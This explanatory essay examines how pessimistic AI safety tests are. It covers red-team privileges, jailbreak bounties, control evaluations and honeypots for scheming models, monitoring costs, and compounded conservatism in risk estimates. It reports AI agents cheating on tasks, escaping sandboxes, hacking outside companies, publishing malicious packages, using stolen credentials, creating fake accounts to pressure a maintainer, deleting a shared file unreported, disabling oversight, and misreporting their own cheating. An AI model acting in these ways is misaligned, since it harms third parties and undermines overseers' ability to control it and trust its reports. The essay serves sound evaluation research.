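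Testers who can take requests in any order can fulfil the easy ones and skip the rest. That freedom protects the developer if its experts have guessed wrong about which steps an attacker needs help with. But a novice needs the answers in the order the project requires, and one step that the model won't explain may stop the whole project, so fulfilling ten easy requests out of thirty doesn't get a tester a third of the way to a weapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest sorting the requests by stage and scoring testers on the stage where they did worst. Testers then keep most of their freedom but can't get a high score from easy requests alone.

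Account bans are hard to test because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses, which makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore switch the bans off, tell testers when they would have lost an account, and add hours to their score. A second team estimates how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for methods that testers can't legally use. If the added hours are right, switching off the bans doesn't make the test too pessimistic, but if the developer forgets to add them, the test ignores the protection that bans provide.

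The timing of patches can also give testers an advantage over real attackers. A developer may plan to fix newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of requests before the first fix. A novice attacker could use only a few answers a day, so in the worked example the developer also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

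### Who knows the right answer

A novice who asks a model for a laboratory procedure usually can't tell whether the reply is correct. A tester often can, either because the developer has supplied the answer or because a grader marks each attempt. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways of grading a red team:

| Grading method | Does the tester know the answer? | What happens after a wrong submission |
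|---|---|---|
| Most realistic | No | A heavy penalty, because a novice who acted on wrong information would lose time |
| Intermediate | No | No penalty, but testers can submit only once every five minutes |
| Most conservative | Yes | The same as in the intermediate method |

The main example uses the intermediate method. The most conservative method greatly overestimates what a real attacker could get from the model, because a tester who has the answer can see exactly where the model went wrong and press it on that point. The developer even has to forbid testers from pasting the answer into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

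The conservative method does solve a practical problem, though, because it puts all testers in the same position. In a long-running test, testers get requests they have already fulfilled. If the developer uses harmless stand-ins for the real questions, the answers may also be on the internet. Once some testers know the answers, the realistic method is no longer realistic.

Even the intermediate method tells testers how each attempt scored, which attackers don't learn. Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of its filters, with eight questions about chemical weapons and a grader that gave feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. Someone of the same skill working without a grader would probably need more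 than 50 hours, but the challenge can't show how many more, because everyone in it had the grader.

### Removing one privilege at a time

A developer can measure how much a red team's extra privileges affect the result by repeating the test, removing one more privilege each time and recording the change. In a hypothetical case, testers with every privilege might need two hours per fulfilled request, and the developer would then track that time as privileges are removed.

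| Test conditions | Hours per fulfilled request | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Every privilege | 2 | – |
| Testers no longer know the answers | 5 | 2.5 times |
| They must also take requests in a realistic order | 9 | 1.8 times |
| They also face account bans | 20 | 2.2 times |

Together, the three privileges made the attack look ten times easier. If a dangerous project needs 30 answers, it would take 60 hours based on the first row, or a week and a half of full-time work, and 600 hours based on the last row, or 15 weeks. A developer might reasonably withhold a model if the project would take 60 hours but release it if it would take 600.

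Bans account for 11 of the 18 extra hours, but the answers made the biggest proportional difference. The right comparison depends on how the privilege works. Bans add hours if getting round a ban takes a fixed time, while removing the answers multiplies the hours because knowing them speeds up every attempt.

Testers learn with practice, so each row needs a new, randomly assigned group and requests that group has not seen. In the lower rows, some testers will fulfil no requests before time runs out. The developer should record them as needing more than the time allowed, because leaving them out would make the attack look easier than it is. The 20 hours in the last row are still an expert's, so the developer would have to recruit novices to remove the advantage that comes from skill.

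A developer could also misuse the ladder by weakening the team until the model passed. To guard against this, the developer can describe the expected attackers before testing, as both Zhang and the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) advise. Readers can then check whether those attackers lack each privilege the developer removed.

### A ladder measured in privacy research

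Privacy researchers have measured a ladder of this kind for a different attack. A model trained on medical records or private messages may reveal whether a particular person's data was used in training. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that limits this leak, and developers usually obtain it by adding random noise during training.

A number called epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, anything an attacker observes can be at most e^ε times as likely with the record in the data as without it. At ε = 0 the attacker learns nothing. At ε = 4 an observation can be about 55 times as likely, which would be strong evidence that the record was there.

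The proof behind the guarantee makes the pessimistic assumption that an attacker sees the model after every step of training and can tamper with the updates, although most companies release only the finished model. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how much these powers matter by building six attackers, from one who could only query the finished model to one with every power the proof allows. They trained models with and without a chosen record, usually in 1,000 trials, and had each attacker guess whether the record had been included. They then calculated the minimum size of the leak from the attackers' mistakes.

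The proven limit on the leak was 4. The attacker with every power reached 3.6, so the limit is nearly tight for that attacker. The weakest attacker, querying a model trained on a standard set of small photographs, reached only 0.31. As ratios, the two leaks are about 37 and about 1.4.

Part of the fall comes from statistical caution. The weakest attacker guessed "present" for 1.7% of the models that had the record and 0.2% of those that didn't, a ratio of 8.5. With so few correct guesses, Nasr and colleagues could be confident only of the 1.4. A developer comparing the steps of a red-team ladder should give the uncertainty at each one, or readers may mistake the effect of a small sample for slack.

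The value of each privilege also depended on which others the attacker had. Seeing all the intermediate models barely helped until the attacker could also change the planted record at each step. On a set of shopping records with a proven limit of 2, the measured leak then rose from 0.25 to 0.37. A developer who removes privileges in only one order can attribute the leak to the wrong one, so a few combinations are worth testing.

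A small leak to the attacker with the least access can mean that such attackers are limited or that the attack was poor. Nasr and colleagues raised both possibilities, and later audits showed that some of the attacks had been poor. Nasr and colleagues had needed a specially built dataset to get close to the proven limit. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports leaks close to the limit on ordinary data when the attacker sees every update. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) then improved the attack for people who see only the finished model. With a proven limit of 10, the measured leak on the photographs rose from 0.69 to 4.96, which closed nearly half of the gap.

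The attacker in the test that produced the 4.96 could choose the model's starting values, which is an extra power, though a plausible one when a company starts from a public model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also followed the common practice of choosing the cut-off for a "present" guess after seeing which one gave the largest leak. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated earlier audits with valid methods and got figures 5% to 93% smaller. They warn that the uncorrected practice can raise a false alarm about a system that keeps its guarantee. A developer would make a similar mistake by reporting the speed of the fastest of fifty testers as typical.

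Modi, Balaji and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) that audits can now come within about 30% of the proven limit under many kinds of access. They also modified the usual training method so that existing attacks found almost no leak. They concede that either the modified method is more private than the theory predicts or the attacks are missing a leak.

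Modi and colleagues also point out that whoever trains the model can often keep attackers weak, for example by never publishing the intermediate models. The same reasoning applies to red teams. A developer has some control over account bans, so it can factor in how much they slow an attacker down. It shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance of its filters, because it has much less control over what people find out about them.

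### What a small team can miss

In privacy research, no attack can beat the proven limit if the software is correct. Red teaming offers no such guarantee, so even a team with every privilege can make a system look safer than it is, especially if the team is small.

Suppose that 5,000 people attack a system and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. If the developer hires 20 testers who are each fifty times as likely to succeed, with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them finds a jailbreak is only 64%. More than a third of the time, the team would find nothing in a system that the crowd would almost certainly break. The developer would need about 98 such testers to match the crowd.

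Real success rates can be lower than 5%. In Anthropic's challenge, about 1.2% of the people who got past the first question answered all eight. A random team of 20 from that group would have had about a 21% chance of including at least one person who could answer all eight.

The calculation assumes that attackers work independently. In practice they copy one another, and 5,000 people trying the same few tricks will explore less than 5,000 independent attackers would. But once one person finds a jailbreak, everyone else can copy it, including people who could never have found it themselves.

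It is less clear how much an expert's jailbreak helps a novice. Anthropic gave eight novices a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them, and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Their plans scored about the same as those of eight people with only the internet, and well below those of eight people using a model without safeguards. The groups were small, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak would help as little. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and reports that the answers obtained with them are nearly as accurate as those from a model without safeguards.

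Clymer and colleagues would have the developer use skilled contractors to test in depth and an open competition with cash rewards to recruit many attackers of its own.

### Signs that a team is too strong or too weak

If a red team breaks every system it tests, the developer should compare systems by how many hours the team needed. The team may be too strong if it succeeds only when given the answers or the grader's feedback, if nearly all its successes come from the easiest requests, or if novices can't use the responses it extracts. Clymer and colleagues warn that tests this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

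The clearest sign of a weak team is that outsiders succeed where it failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for one version of the company's filters. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Small counts can also make a system look safer than it is. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final version. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The bounty testers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the version that the outside experts broke. At that rate, testers would find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The final version may well be stronger, but this comparison is weak evidence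 for it.

A bounty can also be too small to attract skilled attackers. As signs of this, Anthropic watches for universal jailbreaks selling for more than it pays and for a fall in the number of active testers. A more direct check, adapted from Kaur's positive control, is to plant a known weakness in a test copy of the safeguards and see whether the team finds it. If testers who have the answers and face no bans still miss it, the developer shouldn't treat their failure to break the real system as a cautious result.

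## Tests that assume the model is working against its developers

Red teams usually play the role of people outside the company. In a test that assumes the model is adversarial, they play the role of the model itself, whether or not the developer believes it is hostile. Observing the model's behavior can't settle whether it is hostile, because a scheming model might pass the same tests as an honest one.

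Even a well-disguised test could miss a scheming model. Balesni and colleagues discuss *honeypots*, staged situations in which a model appears to have a chance to do something forbidden, such as reducing the oversight of its own work. A scheming model that believed a honeypot was real might still hold back because the risk of getting caught was too high, or it might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch. If a model misbehaved on one opportunity in 10,000, there would be about a 90% chance that it misbehaved in none of 1,000 honeypots, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a deployment with a million similar opportunities. Balesni and colleagues would therefore also want evidence from the model's written reasoning or its internal activations, though they wrote in 2024 that researchers had hardly begun to validate methods that use activations.

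### What the assumption does to a risk estimate

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors:

risk = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance of an unacceptable outcome, if it does

A test that assumes the model is working against its developers treats a model that can scheme as certain to try. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 50% chance of being able to scheme, and an attempt would have a 2% chance of getting past the developer's protections. Under the test's assumption, the risk is 1%. If a model with the ability had only a 5% chance of using it, the risk would be 0.05%, and the test would overstate it by a factor of 20. If that chance were 50%, the test would overstate the risk by a factor of only 2.

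There is no agreed way to estimate how likely a model is to have hostile motives. Balesni and colleagues thought that arguments about a model's aims were too immature to be the main basis of a safety case and could only supplement other evidence. A developer can measure how much a red team's extra tools matter by removing them one at a time, but it can't measure the effect of assuming a hostile motive this way, because it doesn't know the model's real motives. It knows that the assumption can make its estimate of scheming risk too high but not too low, and it can't tell how large the error is.

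The formula also covers only scheming. It leaves out harm that a model causes through haste or misunderstanding, so a developer could be very pessimistic about the model's motives and still underestimate the total risk.

### Finding a red team that can play the model

In a *control evaluation*, the developer specifies the protections it will use, such as monitoring, human review and limits on the model's access. A red team takes the model's role and tries to cause a specified bad outcome despite these protections. If the team fails, the developer argues that the model would fail too, whatever its aims.

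Balesni and colleagues add a judge, who decides whether the outcome is serious enough to matter, whether the test is a good way to check for it, and whether the attack is fair. The staff who designed the protections can object before the judge rules, for example by pointing out that an attack relies on access the model will never have. Such objections remove some of the test's excess pessimism before the company pays for a safeguard against the attack. If the protections fail a fair test, the staff improve them and the process starts again. The red team can also propose new attacks after release, and the judge can then pause the deployment.

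A red team's failure to get past the protections shows little about what the model could do unless the team is better at getting past them than the model is. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a team meets this condition, and they are unsure whether any team could meet it for a sufficiently capable AI system. Having the team and the model compete directly wouldn't settle this, because a model hiding its aims would also have a reason to hide its skill.

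People may still have been better than AI agents at subversion in early 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an unofficial summary of an assessment by METR, reports that AI agents scored about 72% on an evaluation of subversion and human experts about 90%. The gap isn't large, and developers have since released stronger models.

Balesni and colleagues list four advantages that the red team can have over the model to make up for a possible lack of skill. The team can try again after a failure, whereas a failed attempt by the model would probably expose it. The team can also know the company's security arrangements, use tools that the model lacks, such as a search engine, and get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts.

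Being able to try again can make a large difference. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, whether the team or the model makes it. A team with 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that gets only one attempt has a 2% chance, so the test overstates the danger by a factor of about 32. If the model were more skilled than the team and had a 20% chance per attempt, the test would overstate the danger by a factor of only about three. If the model had an 80% chance per attempt, the test would understate the danger.

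These advantages may make the test too pessimistic, or they may only make up for the testing team being less skilled than the model. Which is true depends on the difference in skill, which the developer can't measure well, and on the protections themselves. If the developer often overlooks failed attempts, the model can try again too, and the team's advantage shrinks.

### The cost when the model is not an adversary

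Suppose a model takes a million actions a day inside a company and a monitor flags 1% of them as suspicious. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 833 hours to review one day's 10,000 flags, a full day's work for 104 reviewers.

If the model isn't an adversary, nearly all of those actions are harmless. If ten of the million are harmful and the monitor catches nine, the other 9,991 flags are false alarms. A reviewer who checks 96 flags a day would find a harmful action about once every twelve working days. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers become less vigilant during routine work and long periods without incidents, so frequent false alarms can also weaken the protection that review provides.

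The rate of ten in a million is invented, but real rates can also be very low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found through monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. That is fewer than 100 circumventions and fewer than two cases of clear dishonesty per million outputs.

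A developer worried only about honest mistakes could review a random 5% of the flags in about 42 hours and estimate the error rate from that sample. A sample isn't enough if the model may be working against the developer, because one harmful action among the 9,500 unread flags could cause a disaster. The assumption that the model may be adversarial therefore accounts for about 790 of the 833 hours.

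AI reviewers can do most of this reading. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work for signs that a model had reached the real internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Reading these at five minutes each would have taken a person about 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

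A developer that seriously assumed Claude was an adversary couldn't rely on Claude's reviews. It would have to pay people to do the reviews or use a weaker model that it trusted, which might miss more problems.

### Three levels of pessimism about a model

A developer can be pessimistic about a model without assuming that it is working against its developers. The table lists three assumptions, from mildest to most severe.

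| Assumption | What it predicts | Evidence that bears on it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may err | Mistakes that are about as common whether or not anyone is watching | Error rates on ordinary work | Check a random sample |
| The model may cut corners | Broken rules when breaking them helps to finish a task | Cheating rates, and incidents in tests or real use | Limit access, and check how the model got its result |
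| The model may plan against its developers | Good conduct when it expects scrutiny, and hidden work towards other aims | Concealment from the developer, deliberate failure in tests, or aims unrelated to the task | Control evaluations and close review |

Evidence for one of these assumptions can be poor evidence for another. A model that deletes someone's file to finish its task has taken a shortcut, but that doesn't show it has aims of its own. A low cheating rate doesn't rule out scheming, since a scheming model would have good reason not to cheat where testers might see it.

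### Evidence that models cut corners

Most current evidence is about cutting corners. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

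Cheating rates vary so widely that the same assumption can be realistic for one model and pessimistic for another. The assumption that a model will cheat on this kind of task is correct more than half the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but less than 1% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers should therefore measure the cheating rate of their own model, preferably on the work it will do.

Rates also depend on the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. It had not prompted any model to cheat. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted cases may have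 missed some.

The models' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. When the institute asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute cautioned that cheating does not show a human-like intention to deceive. These answers still mean that a developer shouldn't use a model's own account of its work to decide which flags to ignore.

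Some of this behaviour has occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that a site had restricted, and got round a limit in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

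Cybersecurity tests have produced worse cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September also happened during hacking exercises. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

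Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight.

Another incident occurred at the AI Security Institute, which had run the same hacking exercise 122 times across several models. It had given the models internet access on purpose and turned off their cyber safeguards. The institute found that in 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs.

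In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to The Record, the institute asked for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident because the design of its own test had partly made the incident possible.

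Deceiving a stranger to finish an assigned task is serious misconduct and a reason not to assume that a model will behave well once it has access to real systems, but it isn't evidence of a plan against the developer. Anthropic believes that the four incidents it assessed in September would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That kind of barrier is useful whether or not the model is scheming, and a developer can justify it by the known tendency to cut corners alone.

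### Evidence about planning against developers

There is much less evidence of planning. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the institute gave four Claude models safety research to do and a credible chance to undermine it quietly, and that none did so unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview also found no deliberate underperformance and no long-running strategic deception. Honest models would be expected to produce these results, but so would careful schemers. The results do make it less likely that the models were careless schemers, which testers would have had a better chance of catching.

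One result from the September assessment is weak evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the harm its actions might have caused, and the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This looks a little like concealment, but the model's answers were generally inconsistent, and Anthropic found that the model had never tried to hide the evidence of its actions.

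A model that cuts corners may also go on to worse behavior. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which an experimental model, trained on real coding environments, began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either. In August 2026, according to InternetUA, further Anthropic research found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. A developer that finds a high cheating rate therefore has some reason to look harder for hidden aims.

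According to URIBurner's summary, METR's assessment covered 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start minimal rogue deployments, which means operating on a small scale outside their company's control. This judgement about what could have happened is a reason to run control evaluations, even though nobody has shown that a released model is scheming.

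Developers have begun to publish arguments about this danger. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) defined *sabotage risk* as the risk that a model's autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and argued that this risk was not significant for its models from the summer of 2025. The report excludes cases where people's harmful intentions are central. Its evidence includes tests of whether the models could plan subversion and whether they would deliberately do research badly, and an outside evaluation by Apollo Research. The report therefore considers both how the models tend to behave and what they could do if they were hostile.

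Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. A report that gives a model credit for good conduct will be less pessimistic than one that assumes hostility, but it depends more on the tests of conduct. Those tests have already failed once. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the four incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one.

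### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Much of the research on scheming uses invented scenarios, and some researchers think their colleagues read too much into the results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but did not check whether such combinations could arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

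Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory, and too readily describes models in terms of human motives. In one experiment they review, researchers told a model that it should achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, but it may have been either scheming or following an emphatic instruction.

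Summerfield and colleagues also separate *capability*, whether a model can do something, from *propensity*, whether it tends to try. A scenario that pushes the model hard can show capability, but it is poor evidence of propensity. This matters little in a control evaluation, which assumes the propensity and measures only the capability. But a developer who uses the same scenario to estimate how likely the model is to scheme could be seriously misled, because the pressure in the prompt may have produced the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

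Defenders of artificial tests reply that more natural tests can't show that a strategic model is safe either, for the reasons Balesni and colleagues give. If researchers discount bad behaviour because the scenario was artificial and good behaviour because the model might have been pretending, no behavioural test can change anyone's mind. Anthropic argues that constructed scenarios are useful because they give developers concrete examples of an otherwise abstract threat, so developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

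The incidents of 2026 weaken one common reason for discounting a model's bad behaviour, that the model thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AI Security Institute's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings a simulation.

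Summerfield and colleagues worry that researchers read too much into a model's words as evidence against it, but Anthropic has made the opposite mistake, reading too much into Claude's words in Claude's favour. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

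Better results from newer models are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about the comparison because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. After studying the institute's incident, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Crediting training with the whole improvement assumes that the models would behave as well outside a test.

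The control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues ask for can help with both problems. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted models from points partway through the original incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When it made the signs of a real environment clearer to Mythos 5, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Neither result proves or rules out scheming, but they give a developer a reason that the original transcripts alone could not provide to trust Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5 to respect a clearly stated limit.

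## Calculating the slack between the test and the realistic threat

A red team that works ten times faster than a real attacker doesn't necessarily overstate the risk tenfold, because hours and test scores measure how hard a test is, while a decision to deploy depends on how much harm the developer expects. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass and fail rates. It also combined failure rates with estimates of how common the dangerous situation is in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in deployment risk.

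A developer can find the slack in the risk itself by running the same calculation with the test's assumptions and then with realistic ones, and comparing the results. Knowing which assumptions to change is the hard part.

### Listing the inputs

The developer should start by listing every number in the risk estimate, marking the ones set cautiously, and giving each a realistic range. The table does this, with invented figures, for an imaginary AI assistant that might help novices build a weapon.

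| Input | Value in the estimate | Set cautiously? | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts each year | 100 | No, a best guess | 40 to 150 |
| Share of attempts that last over six months | 5% | No, a best guess | 2% to 8% |
| Chance that a long attempt succeeds without AI | 1% | No, a best guess | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| Hours needed to get one answer past the safeguards | 2 | Yes, from expert testers who knew the answers | 5 to 20 |
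| Damage per success | $2 billion | Yes, from a worst case | $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion |

The cautious end of a range is sometimes the low end. For example, when a developer estimates how much risk the AI adds, it is cautious to assume a low chance of success without AI, because that attributes more of the risk to the AI. The safest way to tell which end is cautious is to change one input at a time and see whether the final estimate rises or falls.

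Some cautious choices are hard to spot because they look like routine technical decisions. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then estimated cancer risks from chemicals. EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that industry would use a new dye for 40 years, although the average dye lasted less than a third of that time. Its "maximum individual risk" was the risk to someone who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, without leaving even to go to school. When it had tests on several strains of animal, it used the most sensitive strain. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that most policy makers knew the final figure was an upper bound, but that far fewer knew how many separate steps had raised it.

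AI tests contain similar choices, such as trying 40 versions of an attack and reporting only the most harmful result, or using the fastest tester's time. Both may be reasonable, but they still belong on the list.

The realistic ranges should come from trials where possible, and otherwise from experts. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted experts to say how likely each possible value is, so that policy makers could use the weighted average. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 in 10,000. The average is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious figure but almost twice the most likely one. A developer who replaced every cautious input with its most likely value would therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

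Experts often can't give probabilities for every value. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya note in *Whereof one cannot speak* that a major criticism of probabilistic risk assessment is that such information is lacking. A developer who can defend only a range should run the calculation with both ends of it and report both results, instead of inventing a precise distribution.

### How caution multiplies

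Many risk estimates multiply several inputs together, so small exaggerations can compound into a large one. Nichols and Zeckhauser give a simple example in which an assessor doubles each of five independent factors and gets 32 times the expected risk. They also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered two possible values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

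Developers are more likely to set an input at a chosen percentile than to double it. Suppose an estimate is the product of five independent inputs, and the developer sets each one at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose also that each input is *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the natural-log scale. Each input then has about a two-thirds chance of falling between half and twice its median.

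The 95th percentile of each input is e^(1.645 × 0.7) ≈ 3.16 times its median. Multiplying five of these percentiles together gives an estimate 316 times the median risk.

The true spread of the product is much narrower than that, because the five inputs are unlikely to all be high at once. The product has a log standard deviation of 0.7 × √5, or about 1.57, so its 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 1.57), or about 13, times the median, and its mean is about 3.4 times the median. The developer's estimate is therefore 24 times the true 95th percentile and 93 times the mean. It falls at about the 99.99th percentile of the risk, so a developer who meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk has accepted a chance of about 1 in 8,500.

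*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that the size of this effect depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is, and the percentile the assessor chooses. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways to measure it. An assessor can divide the cautious estimate by the true value at the intended percentile, which gives 24 in the example, or find the percentile the estimate actually reaches, which is the 99.99th.

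A developer needs both measures because the percentile doesn't show how large the overestimate is. If the five inputs were much less uncertain, with a log standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate would still be at the 99.99th percentile but only 2.5 times the true 95th percentile. Cullen examined five published analyses as well as simple products like this one, and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

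Safety cases can encourage even more caution, because each claim in the argument needs support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of a cybersecurity safety case with seven components. They found that if the components are independent and must all hold, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole.

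Requiring 95% confidence that none of the five inputs exceeds its cautious value would be the right standard for claims that must all be true. It is too strict for numbers that a developer multiplies, because one input can be higher than expected without making the total risk high, as long as others are lower. To meet this standard, the developer would have to set each cautious value at about the input's 99th percentile, and the product would then be about 250 times the true 95th percentile of the risk.

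A better method is to apply caution once, at the end. A computer draws a random value from each input's realistic range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The developer can then read the mean and the 95th percentile from the results. Assessors call this a Monte Carlo simulation, and a spreadsheet can run one with five inputs.

### Correlated inputs and missing routes

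The figure of 24 depends on the inputs being independent. An attacker with more money may also have more skill and patience, so several inputs can be high together. The next table repeats the calculation with different correlations between the logarithms of the five inputs.

| Correlation between inputs | Percentile of the cautious estimate | Ratio to the true 95th percentile | Ratio to the mean |
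|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99th | 24 | 93 |
| 0.2 | 99.7th | 10 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 98th | 3.7 | 8 |
| 1 | 95th | 1 | 0.7 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between the inputs cuts the exaggeration by more than half. If the inputs always rise and fall together, setting each at its 95th percentile gives exactly the 95th percentile of the risk. That estimate is below the mean risk, because a few extremely bad cases pull the mean up. A developer who assumes the inputs are independent without checking could conclude that the test has a large margin when it has none.

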